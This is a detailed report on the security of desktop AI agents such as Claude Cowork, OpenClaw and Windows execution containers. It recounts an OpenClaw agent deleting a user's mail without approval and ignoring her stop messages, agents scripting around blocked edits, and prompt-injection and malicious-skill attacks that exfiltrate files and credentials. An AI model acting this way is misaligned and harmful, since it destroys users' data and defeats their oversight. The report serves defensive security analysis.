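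Anthropic tells users to monitor Claude while it works, but Cowork makes them less likely to do so. On recent versions of macOS, Claude works in background windows by default so that users can do something else. They can instead choose "Full control", which lets Claude take over the screen. This makes its actions easier to follow, but users lose much of the convenience.

### Control from a phone

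Dispatch lets users ask Claude to use their desktop computer while they are away from it. The user writes in one continuous conversation, and Claude starts a separate session for each task. These sessions can use the files, connectors and applications available on the desktop. The computer has to be awake, with the Claude Desktop app open.

The user sees results rather than each step. If a task needs permission, she receives the prompt remotely. If she doesn't answer within ten minutes, Cowork denies the request and continues without that action, according to Anthropic's *Run tasks in the background with Dispatch*. Denying the request is a sensible default when she is away, though the result may be incomplete. When she does answer, she has to judge the request without seeing the desktop.

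Anthropic's *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork* warns that a manipulated instruction or phishing link could lead to actions that are "difficult or impossible to undo". It tells users to connect the two devices only if they accept everything the agents could do, not just what users intend.

By November, Anthropic had closed Dispatch to new users and was directing them to cloud sessions. A user can also control these from a phone, but they have less access to her computer than Dispatch does. A cloud session can use her local files only if she started it on the desktop or scheduled it, and only while the desktop app is open.

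### Flaws that researchers reported

Two days after the January launch, the security company PromptArmor showed that a document with hidden instructions could make Cowork send a user's confidential file to an attacker. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a test with real-estate records in which the stolen file contained financial figures and partial US social security numbers. Cowork never asked for approval. The test used Claude Haiku, a small model, but PromptArmor reported a similar theft of customer records with Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model.

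The virtual machine worked as designed and blocked most internet addresses, but its allowlist included Anthropic's own service, and the file was uploaded through that service to the attacker's Anthropic account. An allowlist gives little protection if one of the allowed destinations accepts uploads from anyone.

The researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the weakness before Cowork existed, and Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it. After PromptArmor's report, the company first stressed that users should watch what the agent does. *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reports that Anthropic then confirmed plans to change the virtual machine and how it interacts with the vulnerable service, but did not confirm that it had made the changes. Moving the sandbox to the cloud wouldn't solve the problem by itself, since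 the file left through a permitted connection.

A different flaw, from July 2026, broke the isolation itself. OECD's *Claude Cowork AI Escapes Sandbox, Exposes Sensitive Mac Files* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, reports that researchers at Accomplish AI found a way for the agent to leave its virtual machine on macOS and read SSH keys and cloud credentials. According to the entry, about 500,000 users were exposed, and Anthropic has addressed the issue. An AI system wrote the summary, so the figure needs some caution, and exposure doesn't mean that anyone attacked those users.

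Moving Cowork to the cloud reduces the danger of this type of flaw, because code that escapes a cloud sandbox ends up on Anthropic's infrastructure, not on the user's Mac. Companies that keep Cowork local still depend on the virtual machine, which ordinary security software can't inspect from outside. By late November, Anthropic was testing a way for companies to run their monitoring software inside it.

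### Whether an office worker can judge a prompt

Cowork has three permission modes. In Manual, the user approves actions. In Auto, an automated check like the one in Claude Code makes most of these decisions, and Skip removes nearly all checks. Auto is gradually becoming the default on every plan except Enterprise, where the default remains Manual. Anthropic recommends Manual for tasks that involve sensitive files or unfamiliar tools, or where a mistake would be hard to reverse.

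Critics doubt that this advice suits Cowork's users. Anthropic originally told them to look out for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". The programmer Simon Willison, quoted by PromptArmor, objected that this isn't fair to people who don't program. Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace told Apostol that technically skilled people know how to isolate an agent or avoid a risky connector, but Cowork's intended users usually don't. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* argues that ordinary people can't defend themselves at all, because they can learn to spot phishing emails but not prompt injections.

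Office workers can judge some approval prompts better than others. They can't be expected to find an error in a shell command, and Anthropic now tells them not to try to validate each one. But if a prompt shows an email with its recipient and attachment, an office worker may judge it better than any programmer, because she knows who should receive the attachment. Connectors can show prompts like this. A request to use Outlook through the screen is much harder to judge, since it doesn't show which messages Claude will open or send.

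In Auto mode, selecting "Always allow" for a connector's tool removes the automated check on that tool, unless the connector marks it as destructive. A tool that sends email could therefore run without a person or a classifier reviewing the message. The wording of the option can hide this, and a user may think she is only avoiding repeated questions.

Companies on Team and Enterprise plans have somewhat better protection. In each new task, members must by default approve connector tools that can make changes. But most custom connectors don't label which tools only read data, so Cowork requires approval for all of them. Office workers may also tire of the prompts, as the testers did in Anthropic's coding experiment.

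### What office workers cannot undo

Anthropic's *Navigating the Claude desktop app* points out that a programmer who dislikes an agent's edit can usually restore the previous version from git. This isn't possible if the agent has also destroyed the only copy of the git history.

Office work is harder to reverse because much of it consists of telling other people things. If Claude mistakenly attaches a colleague's salary to an email to the head of finance, the employee can send a correction, but she can't make him forget the salary once he has seen it. A shared document's version history may restore the old text, but a colleague may already have copied the wrong figure into an offer to a customer. Withdrawing a link shared with an outsider doesn't remove the copy that the outsider downloaded.

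The harm in these cases comes from an extra copy or from someone acting on false information. Backups don't help, because nothing is missing. A prompt before deletion is useful, but it protects against a different kind of mistake.

Anthropic advises users not to schedule tasks that send messages, make purchases or take other actions that are hard to undo. It also holds them responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf, including messages, transactions and scheduled work.

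A more practical arrangement is for Claude to prepare the email and the employee to send it. Cowork is introducing an "Always ask" setting that can apply to a single tool, such as the one that sends mail. The user is then prompted just before the email is sent, which can't be undone, and can read the finished message first. However, Claude may be able to get the same result with another tool, and an agent with access to the screen could click "Send" itself.

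PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* shows what can happen without such a pause. Microsoft's similarly named agent works with the user's Microsoft permissions and approved some emails and Teams messages automatically. PromptArmor used hidden instructions to make it send out financial records and personal data, and reports a high success rate even with the much newer Claude Opus 4.7.

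### Personal Computer, My Computer and Muse

Perplexity's Personal Computer and Manus's My Computer both extend a cloud agent to the user's own machine. Perplexity designed its product for a Mac that stays switched on. The agent can use the Mac's files and applications, while much of the work runs on Perplexity's servers. My Computer is part of Manus's desktop app and can run terminal commands with the user's approval. Both products act on the device with the user's privileges, so they belong in or very near the category, but as with Cowork's cloud sessions, it is unclear how much of the harness runs on the device.

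Meta's Muse, a personal assistant that the company began releasing on 8 September 2026, fits this category less well. IT Brew's *AI agents with access to internal systems are a security concern* reports that Muse can access large amounts of user data, and discusses the risk mainly in terms of employees who keep company information on their own phones. A phone app normally gets only the permissions that its user grants, so Muse doesn't meet the condition about access rights on a phone.

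Muse soon attracted complaints about privacy. On 19 September, Jason Aten, a writer for *Inc.* magazine, claimed that it was reading his private messages. Two days later, a previously unknown security flaw became public, and on 28 September a ZDNet review called Muse "the worst AI agent for privacy". Meta disputes Aten's claim and has patched the flaw. When IT Brew asked for comment, Meta spokesman Tracy Clayton referred it to the company's blog posts about Muse's safety and security.

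## OpenClaw: a personal agent that runs continuously

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that runs continuously on its user's computer and takes instructions through messaging applications such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Signal. The user can text it from a train to ask for a document on the computer at home. It can also start work without being asked, for example by checking the user's email every half hour.

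The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger started OpenClaw in November 2025. Xakep's *ИИ-агент или угроза?* (2026), a Russian chronology of OpenClaw's security problems, reports that he described building it in a few weeks by vibe coding, with little testing or thought for security. He first called it Clawdbot, but Anthropic objected that the name sounded like Claude. He renamed it Moltbot and then, at the end of January 2026, OpenClaw.

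The agent spread quickly. TechTarget's *The OpenClaw security risks every CISO needs to know* cites the security company Bitsight, which counted 679 installations open to the public internet on 27 January and 31,674 on 8 February. An ordinary installation accepts connections only from its own computer, so the total was probably much larger. By May, more than 360,000 GitHub users had starred the project, though people can star a project without using it.

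### The parts and what each adds to reach

OpenClaw is built around the Gateway, which ClawDocs' community guide *Core Concepts* describes as a single long-running process. The Gateway runs the agent's loop, tools, schedule and connections to chat services, usually as a background service. When it runs under the user's account, it has the same rights on the device (D in the formula for reach) as Claude Code without a sandbox.

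By default, the Gateway accepts connections only from programs on the same computer, including the user's browser. In February, Oasis Security found that a script on a malicious website could connect to the Gateway through a visitor's browser and try passwords until one worked. The attacker would then have had full control of the agent, according to TechRadar's *OpenClaw has yet another major security flaw*. The project released a fix within 24 hours.

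Some users had opened the Gateway to the internet by mistake. Xakep reports that the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly checked several dozen such installations by hand and found eight with no protection. One of them exposed a code that would have let anyone link a phone to the owner's Signal account.

Messaging channels give the agent access to more accounts. If the user connects her own WhatsApp, the agent can read her private conversations and write to her contacts in her name. According to OpenClaw's *Security* documentation page, it can also send messages across services by default, so a remark from a family chat could end up in the company's Slack. Channels also let other people send text to the model. On most services, OpenClaw replies to an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of processing the message, and it works only in groups that the user has approved.

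The scheduler runs the model, usually every 30 minutes, for a check called the heartbeat, but gives it no additional privileges. If nothing needs attention, the model returns a short message saying so. The Agent Stack's *OpenClaw Architecture* explains that an agent might act at three in the morning because the clock creates an event, the Gateway queues it, the model runs, and a tool carries out the action.

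OpenClaw keeps its memory in ordinary text files, with long-term facts in one file and daily notes in others. These files don't give the agent any extra privileges, but they collect private information in one place and influence later runs. If an attacker plants an instruction in a coding agent's memory, it can't take effect until the developer starts another session, whereas in OpenClaw it may take effect at the next heartbeat.

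Skills can extend the agent's reach the most. A skill is a folder of plain-language instructions, often with scripts. The user or the agent can install skills from ClawHub, the project's public registry. A skill that manages a calendar needs access to that calendar, so new skills tend to add to C, the part of reach that comes from credentials. Without a sandbox, any script in the folder also runs with the user's privileges.

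*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, a survey of agents of this type, points out that the model chooses tools as it runs, so the same instructions in a skill can lead to different tool calls from one run to the next. Even a user who reads a skill carefully before installing it can't be sure what the agent will do with it.

### Running without a person present

A developer using Claude Code is usually near the terminal to answer its prompts. OpenClaw runs continuously, so it may need permission while the user is asleep. It then has to drop the action, wait for an answer, or rely on permission the user gave in advance. Waiting is safest when an action is hard to undo, but it removes much of the reason for running an agent overnight.

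The schedule also gives an attacker more chances. An agent that checks its user's mail at every heartbeat does so 48 times a day, and anyone who knows the address can send it text. Trajectory Labs measured a 0.09% attack success rate against Claude models in bypass mode. At that rate, an attacker who sent one new message per heartbeat would have about a 4% chance of succeeding at least once each day, if the attempts were independent. The rate for OpenClaw could be quite different, since the test used another harness.

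Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, appeared alongside OpenClaw. Agents read it on a schedule, so one malicious post could reach many of them, according to Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026).

An agent that runs continuously also needs credentials that work while the user is away, and it matters when the harness checks them. If the harness checks permissions only when a job begins, the agent can keep using a folder even after the user withdraws its access partway through the job. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a summary of the project's own post, reports that Trail of Bits found problems of this kind when it audited OpenClaw, and that the project concluded the harness must keep checking permissions as a job runs.

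A person at the keyboard provides only limited protection, since the script that deleted Craig's files took less than two minutes. A long-running agent also builds up a longer conversation than most sessions, and this contributed to OpenClaw's best-known accident.

### Summer Yue's mailbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on whether AI systems do what people intend. For several weeks she had OpenClaw manage what she called a toy inbox, and it worked well. In February 2026 she gave it her real mailbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026) reproduces her explanation and describes her screenshot of what happened next.

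The agent began deleting mail with shell commands. A comment in one of them described a "nuclear option": trashing every email in the inbox from before 15 February that wasn't on its keep list. Yue was following this on her phone, and at 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on, and she had to run to the Mac mini to stop it.

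According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent later reported that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails, and it saved a new rule to its memory. Some of the damage may have been reversible, because the commands in the screenshot refer to moving mail to the trash, and Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days.

Yue attributed the failure to compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so OpenClaw summarises older messages when a conversation approaches that limit, as FreeAcademy's *Understanding the Gateway* explains. Her real mailbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her instruction to wait. The toy inbox was too small to trigger it, so weeks of good results there gave her almost no evidence about this failure.

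Her explanation is plausible, but CoClaw, a community site, cautions that nobody has independently confirmed it or established her exact set-up. The reason the stop messages failed is even less certain. Readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in command, the single word "stop", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*. All her messages contained other words. OpenClaw also handles one request at a time in each session and queues later messages, according to GoDaddy's *How does OpenClaw work*. Her messages may therefore have waited behind the job they were supposed to stop, though no one has shown this.

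Yue called it a "rookie mistake" in a reply that International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reproduces, and said she had become overconfident. She seems a little hard on herself, since she did give the right instruction. But it existed only as a sentence in the conversation, while the agent's permission to delete mail came from a credential. With a read-only credential, the agent could only have read her mail and made suggestions, whatever the summary left out.

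The new rule in the agent's memory is an improvement because the memory file survives compaction, but the rule is still text that the model may fail to follow.

### Malicious skills

The mailbox accident involved no attacker, but skills give attackers a direct route in, because the user or the agent installs skill files voluntarily. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* notes that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, documented hundreds of malicious skills in February 2026.

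TechBullion's *OpenClaw Has 230,000 GitHub Stars and a Security Problem* gives a more exact number. It reports that an audit of ClawHub found 824 malicious skills, about 20% of the registry, in a campaign called ClawHavoc. Some stole credentials, others installed cryptocurrency-mining software, and a few added the agent to a botnet. The article also promotes a paid OpenClaw service, and its percentage needs particular caution because it implies a registry of only about 4,100 skills, whereas marketplaces offered more than a million by May. The evidence supports the claim that there were hundreds of malicious skills well, but the share a user would encounter today is unknown.

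Microsoft describes how such an attack could proceed. An attacker publishes a skill that looks useful, and a developer or an agent installs it. The skill's code looks for access tokens and for files that hold the agent's standing instructions. With a valid token, the attacker can use ordinary online services in the victim's name, which looks much like the agent's normal work. To keep control, the attacker adds a scheduled task or leaves a tool permanently approved. Removing the skill may not end the attack, because these changes remain.

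The project has since published a threat model that covers ClawHub and provides a command that audits a user's installation for unsafe settings. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* found that the auditing code in an April version of OpenClaw was easy to evade. It recognised one risky function only when the code followed a particular layout. Better code scanning would help, but a skill can also do harm through its plain-language instructions, which contain no code to detect. Limiting what a skill's tools can access would work against both harmful code and harmful instructions.

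### Sixteen attacks on four agents

Pirch and colleagues compare the parts of such an agent with those of an operating system. The harness corresponds to the kernel, tools to system calls, skills to programs, the model's working text to memory, and the heartbeat to the scheduler. The model corresponds to the user. On this view, an agent should remain secure even if someone tricks its model, just as an operating system should remain secure even if someone tricks its user.

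The team chose the most popular agent on GitHub in each of four groups and tried sixteen attacks. Each attack arrived in either a malicious skill or a message from a person the agent already accepted. The researchers ran every agent in a virtual machine, restored it to a clean state before each test, and monitored the operating system to see what the agent actually did. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three tries.

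| Agent | Design | Attacks that worked | Attacks that failed | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features, default settings | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| IronClaw | Security-focused rewrite that runs many tools in sandboxes | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | Small code base, with its optional sandbox on | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| NemoClaw | NVIDIA's wrapper, which runs OpenClaw in a container | 11 | 5 | 0 |

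Sandboxes made the clearest difference. Five attacks were attempts to change the agent's code or settings, or to read its hidden instructions, environment variables or stored credentials. All five worked on OpenClaw, one worked on IronClaw, one worked on NemoClaw, and none worked on Nanobot.

Two attacks succeeded against all four agents. In one, a person retrieved a secret that another user had given the agent. In the other, the agent wrote to someone who had never contacted it. Sandboxing tools doesn't prevent either attack, because both rely on abilities the agent needs for its normal work. All four agents also put trusted and untrusted text into the same context, and none has an equivalent of the barrier that keeps one program out of another's memory.

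OpenClaw's score of sixteen out of sixteen overstates the risk for many users, because eleven of the attacks came from a person the agent already accepted. According to OpenClaw's documentation, one Gateway is meant for a single operator or a team whose members trust each other, and people who don't trust each other should use separate Gateways. This is a fair response to the attacks that steal one user's data for another. It is less convincing for the attacks on stored credentials, since a web page with injected instructions might lead the agent to take the same actions even if it has only one user.

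The comparison also somewhat favours Nanobot, because the researchers turned on its sandbox but left OpenClaw's off. Nanobot's sandbox is off by default, but they turned it on because the project recommends it.

The attacks' success also depended on the model. The main test used the open-weight model Qwen3.5. With GPT-5.5, only five of the sixteen attacks worked on OpenClaw, although the researchers didn't rewrite those that failed. They argue that protection shouldn't depend on a model's refusal. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused to reveal another user's secret in IronClaw, but a simple prompt injection overcame the refusal.

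They conclude that each agent had only some of the known protections, so a project could improve a great deal by combining existing ones. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li and colleagues diagnosed a similar problem in coding agents.

### Where institutions allow it

In guidance published in February 2026, Microsoft called OpenClaw "not appropriate to run on a standard personal or enterprise workstation". It advises organisations that still want to evaluate the agent to use a separate computer or a dedicated virtual machine, with accounts created only for the agent and no sensitive data. Microsoft also advises checking the agent's saved instructions regularly and reinstalling the agent often, on the assumption that someone will eventually compromise it.

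An agent set up fully according to this advice is no longer a workstation agent as defined here, because it doesn't have its user's access rights. It is also much less useful, since an agent that has only its own empty mailbox can't sort the user's mail.

Giving the agent its own computer does not limit what it can do in the user's real accounts if it is connected to them. Yue's agent ran on a Mac mini, but the mail was on Google's servers, so whether she kept anything else on the Mac made no difference. A separate computer reduces D, but C and S (what the agent can do with credentials and signed-in sessions) depend on the accounts the user connects. Microsoft asks for both separate hardware and separate accounts, and for an agent like Yue's the separate accounts matter more.

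Other institutions have chosen different limits:

- In China, government agencies and state-owned companies warned staff in March 2026 not to install OpenClaw on office devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw*. A month earlier, thousands of people had attended OpenClaw training run by a research centre under Shenzhen's health commission.
- In Singapore, IMDA, the government's media and technology regulator, published advice for people who want to experiment with OpenClaw. It notes the limited built-in security and tells users to be ready to add their own safeguards.
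- Meta banned OpenClaw from work devices within a week of Yue's posts and warned employees that they could lose their jobs for installing it, according to TechBullion. The article's promotional purpose makes this weaker evidence than the other cases.
- The software company UiPath built a hardened virtual machine instead of a ban. In UiPath's *Safer defaults for enterprise OpenClaw deployments*, the Gateway runs under an account of its own, can't see home directories, and can write only to its own data folders.

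O'Reilly, who had found the unprotected installations, became OpenClaw's security adviser. But he told Infosecurity Magazine that he would "by no means" give such an agent unrestricted access to his business, and called OpenClaw "both a product and an experiment".

### The case for an agent the user owns

Supporters of OpenClaw think an agent that knows so much about a person should belong to that person. OpenClaw compares the agent to a laptop and describes the arrangement as "Your agent, your machine, your rules". A commercial vendor can change its product at any time, as Anthropic did when it moved individual subscribers' new Cowork tasks to the cloud. Users who dislike a change to OpenClaw can modify the code or keep the old version, including its security flaws.

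The other main argument for OpenClaw is that users can inspect it. ClawDocs' *Architecture Overview* lists memory in readable text, configuration in a standard format, and approval prompts that show the exact command. Yue could open her agent's memory and read the rule it had saved. Openness also helped Pirch and colleagues test the agent in detail, and helped other developers build more secure agents based on the same idea.

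Inspection helps more with mistakes than with attacks, because the agent can usually change the files it keeps about itself. In the sixteen-attack study, an attacker could make OpenClaw erase its own log. Users can copy the logs to another machine, as UiPath does, but most probably won't, and few will read the code of every skill they install.

The guide also claims that with a local model, "nothing ever leaves your machine". This is too strong for an agent that sends WhatsApp messages and browses the web. A local model may also improve privacy at the expense of security if it is easier to manipulate. The difference between Qwen3.5 and GPT-5.5 in the attack study suggests this, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence.

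In *I run OpenClaw. Here's what I hope Microsoft gets right*, Overfield reports that his agent handles scheduled, structured and predictable jobs well but struggles with open-ended ones. Although he trusts his staff, he wouldn't want them to run personal copies with shell access on their workstations. A hobbyist with a spare computer and accounts of little value has a strong case for running their own agent. But an employee's laptop also holds other people's data, and the employee can't accept the risk on their behalf.

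### Ownership, defaults and sandboxes in late 2026

Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said then that OpenClaw would move to a foundation as an open-source project and that OpenAI would continue to support it (Mijares Torres, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, 2026). The OpenClaw Foundation, a US non-profit, now looks after the project and keeps it under the permissive MIT licence. *OpenClaw Foundation*, a page on the jobs site Simplify, says that the foundation took on this role on 8 July and that in September Red Hat announced a version of OpenClaw for companies.

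OpenClaw's code has been thoroughly reviewed. By late April, it had more than 100 published vulnerabilities, five of them critical. The Trail of Bits audit, which the project announced in September, confirmed 24 more, two of high severity and none critical. ClawBeat reports that the project has fixed all those that needed action.

OpenClaw's default settings protect the Gateway better than they protect the computer from the agent. Only the container version is open to the network by default. The tool sandbox is off by default, according to a July copy of OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*. Simplify lists disabled security defaults among the criticisms of version 2.0, which suggests that the sandbox is still off by default.

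In a test published in October, a user ran OpenClaw 2026.9.3 on a Mac mini with a small local model, and the agent read, changed and deleted files outside its assigned workspace (ClawBeat, *I Tested OpenClaw’s Security Boundaries*, 2026). The agent normally works in this workspace, but without a sandbox nothing confines it there. OpenClaw's own audit had flagged the combination of web access and no sandbox as a critical problem. OpenClaw's developers know that running without a sandbox by default is dangerous for some users, and they leave it to those users to change the setting.

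When the user turns the sandbox on, tools run by default in a Docker container, an isolated environment with no network connection or access to the user's files. The user can instead run them on another computer or in OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox system. One mode sandboxes group chats but not the user's main conversation, and another sandboxes every conversation. The Gateway always runs outside the sandbox, and the user can allow particular tools to do the same.

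This would have protected the files on Yue's Mac, but probably not her mail. Her agent used a command-line mail program, which couldn't have contacted Gmail from a container without a network. To let the agent handle her mail, she would have had to give the container network access or run the program outside it, and either way the agent could have deleted her messages.

NemoClaw puts the whole agent, including the Gateway, in a sandbox and asks the operator before the agent connects to an address that isn't on its allowlist. The default allowlist in NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) includes GitHub and Telegram. Data could leak through either, as it did through Anthropic's own service in PromptArmor's attack on Cowork. Windows users may get another option, since Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026)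 announced built-in process isolation for agents.

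## Windows: separating the agent from the user

Since late 2025, Microsoft has been looking for ways to let an agent work on a Windows computer without having all of the user's rights. It first experimented with Agent Workspace, which gave the agent its own account. In June 2026 it previewed Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which offer several degrees of isolation, and on 7 October it released them for Windows 11. Limits in the operating system could cover agents from many vendors if those vendors adopt them, whereas a sandbox like Claude Code's covers only one vendor's product.

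InfoQ's *Windows Platform Security and the Race to Secure AI Agents* (2026) reports that Microsoft wants to position Windows as the trustworthy operating system for autonomous agents. Microsoft also sells the subscriptions that businesses use to manage these agents, so its statements about how well the limits on them work are a vendor's claims.

### Agent Workspace: an account for the agent

Microsoft began releasing Agent Workspace to members of Windows' public testing programme in November 2025. It supported Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks, types and scrolls through applications. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), each agent has its own account and works in a separate Windows session with its own desktop, while the user continues working in their own session.

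The agent's account starts with little access to the user's profile folder, which holds their files and settings. Windows can give it read and write access to six folders in the profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. At first, turning the feature on gave the agent access to all six. A later preview version asked for consent and let the user choose "allow always", "ask every time" or "never allow" for each agent.

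This separation protects credentials more than documents. SSH keys and browser data are normally stored in the user's profile outside the six folders, so the agent can't read them. But the user's consent covers all six folders together, so an agent that needs one spreadsheet can also view and delete the user's photos, and can read any access key saved in a project under Documents.

Because Copilot ran under a separate account, Windows treated it as another user. If the user tried to shut down the computer while Copilot was working, Windows could warn that "Someone else is still using this PC".

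The feature was off by default. Only an administrator could turn it on, and doing so enabled it for everyone who used the computer. Microsoft warned that hidden text in a document or an application's interface could override the agent's instructions and lead to data theft or the installation of malware. A separate account limits what such an attack can reach, but the model can still follow the hidden instructions.

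### Four kinds of container

MXC applies the idea more widely. Cloud Native Now's *Microsoft Introduces Execution Containers to Keep AI Agents in Check* stresses that MXC is a development kit with a common format for policies, not a product that people buy. A developer lists the files and network destinations that a piece of software needs, and MXC translates the list into the controls of whichever container she chooses. The agent can't edit the list.

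Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* describes four types:

| Container | What it separates | Intended use | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | One program and its access to files and the network | Running code that a model has just written | Windows, macOS, Linux |
| Session | The agent's account, desktop and clipboard | Long jobs and work in graphical applications | Windows |
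| Linux subsystem (WSL) | A Linux environment inside Windows | Development with Linux tools | Windows |
| Micro virtual machine | A small simulated computer, through hardware virtualisation | High-risk work; still experimental | Not specified |

A process container is the lightest option. On Windows, according to IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox*, it uses mechanisms based on AppContainer, an existing way to run a program with fewer rights than its user. It uses Seatbelt on macOS and Bubblewrap on Linux, as Claude Code's sandbox does. It adds little delay, so it suits a coding agent that runs tests dozens of times an hour.

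A session container resembles Agent Workspace. The agent has its own desktop and clipboard, so it can't paste a password the user has copied or type into the user's windows. Microsoft also expects the separation to hinder attacks that imitate parts of the user's screen. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to keep your AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reported in July that the first release would support only non-interactive sessions. According to Clubic, agents can operate applications in the October version.

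The Linux container exists mainly for compatibility, since many programming and machine-learning tools are built for Linux. The micro virtual machine is meant to prevent escapes that a process container might allow. A program in a process container shares the core of the operating system with everything else on the computer, so a flaw in that core could let the program escape. Microsoft says research shows that language models are developing the ability to escape sandboxes, and it proposes hardware virtualisation as a stronger barrier for untrusted code and sensitive data.

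The developer also decides whether to put only the code that the model writes into the container, or also the tools and the harness. If the harness stays outside, an error in it can still affect anything the user's account can reach.

### One policy, step by step

Microsoft's October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers* (2026), gives the example of a coding agent that updates a website. Suppose the developer's policy gives the agent read and write access to the project folder, and read-only access to the production server's configuration so that it can learn how the site runs. The container blocks any access the policy doesn't grant, including access to her Documents folder.

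The agent writes the form and runs the build tools, which start several other programs inside the same container. The form works, but the server rejects large files because its configuration sets a low limit. Raising the limit is the fastest fix, so the agent tries to edit the configuration, and Windows blocks the edit. The agent might then write a Python script to make the same edit, as agents have done to get around rules against git. Windows would block that too, because the script runs under the same policy.

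The model receives an error and can tell the developer which setting to change. According to *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026), agents will be able to explain which permission is missing and, where the product supports it, ask a user or administrator to act. If a comment hidden in a downloaded package tells the agent to collect tax returns from Documents, the attempt fails in the same way.

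The policy works as the developer wrote it, but it may grant more access than she realises. Server configurations often contain a database password, and read access is enough to copy it. If the policy also allows connections to the database, the agent can use the password to change live bookings without changing the configuration file. She could prevent this by giving the agent a copy of the configuration with the passwords removed.

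The project folder has a similar weakness. The agent could edit the script that publishes the site, much like the altered code formatter in OpenAI's example. The change would take effect once the developer ran that script outside the container, so she still has to review what the agent wrote.

A process container might have saved most of Craig's files in September. If the policy had allowed access only to the test mirror, and Windows had enforced it on the files the junctions pointed to, the clean-up script would have failed at the first junction. But Claude Code did not yet support MXC, and a policy for the whole workspace could have allowed access to the live project too.

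### Finding out what an agent needs

A policy that is too narrow stops the agent halfway through its work, and developers rarely know in advance every file that a build touches. Clubic describes three modes for working this out:

- Enforcement blocks everything outside the policy.
- Learning blocks the same operations and records each refused attempt in a report.
- Permissive allows the operations and records them. Other Windows protections still apply.

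For the hotel website, the developer might start in learning mode. The build fails because a compiler can't read its own settings folder, and the report lists the folder. She adds it to her policy and tries again. This is safe but slow, because a program that stops at the first refusal reveals only one missing permission per run. One permissive run could show the full list of missing permissions, but nothing would enforce her policy during that run.

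The records need careful reading in either mode because they show what the agent tried to use, which may be more than the task requires. An agent that searched the whole disk for a token would leave entries for every folder it tried to search. A developer who copies the list into her policy would permanently allow the behaviour she wanted to stop. A permissive run is safer on a machine without valuable data.

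The reports are available only for process containers on Windows. Developers who use a session container or run the same policy on a Mac have to find the missing permissions another way.

### Which agents use the containers

Nothing changes for an agent until its developer adopts MXC. Windows has no general switch that puts every agent in a container. Millward lists the products that supported MXC at release:

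- OpenAI's Codex
- GitHub Copilot
- OpenClaw
- Replit, a coding service
- OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox system
- LM Studio and Unsloth AI, which provide software for working with models locally

Microsoft expected later support from Anthropic (for Claude Code), Manus, Perplexity, Hermes Agent, Raycast, Simular, Box, Egnyte and Heidi Health. Claude Code was not supported at release, and its own sandbox doesn't run on native Windows, so a developer who wants isolation there has to arrange it separately, for example by working in a virtual machine.

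Support also differs between products. According to IlSoftware.it, users of the GitHub Copilot app enable "Sandbox new sessions" in a project's settings. In the terminal version, they type /sandbox. On Windows, OpenClaw uses MXC for its Gateway, the process that runs the whole agent and that OpenClaw's own sandbox doesn't cover. This better protects the computer, but not accounts on remote servers, such as Summer Yue's mailbox.

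Older versions of Windows are another obstacle. Process containers require version 24H2 with a recent update, and session containers on 24H2 and 25H2 require a later one.

### Whose name goes in the log

Containers limit an agent's actions, but an employer also wants to know who performed them. If an agent uses an employee's login, the mail server and SharePoint record her name for everything it does. If the customer list is then emailed to an outside address, the log can't show whether she sent it, the agent misunderstood her, or a web page misled the agent. This makes the incident harder to investigate, and the employee may be held responsible for an email she never saw.

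There are three ways to arrange the agent's identity:

| Arrangement | Name in the log | What the agent may do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed login | The employee | Everything she may do | Nobody can separate her actions from the agent's |
| The agent's own account | The agent | Whatever the company has granted the account | The log may not show who asked |
| Both identities on each request | The agent, acting for the employee | Only what both may do | Every service has to support it |

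An agent that uses the employee's login works immediately with almost any application, including the old expense program that Cowork had to operate through the screen. Nobody has to create or maintain another account, and the agent can't exceed the employee's rights. This may be enough for someone who uses an agent on their own computer and accounts.

**The agent's own account** makes the record of activity much clearer. In a session container, Windows gives the agent either a local account or one from Entra, Microsoft's sign-in service for organisations. Microsoft says it attributes all activity in the container to that account. If an attacker takes over the agent, the security team can suspend the agent's account while the employee continues to work.

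The drawback is that someone has to decide what the account may open. Each new task brings a request for more access, and administrators tend to grant rights faster than they withdraw them. An agent shared by several people may also gain access to documents that some of them couldn't open themselves, as with the company-wide assistant that Goel described.

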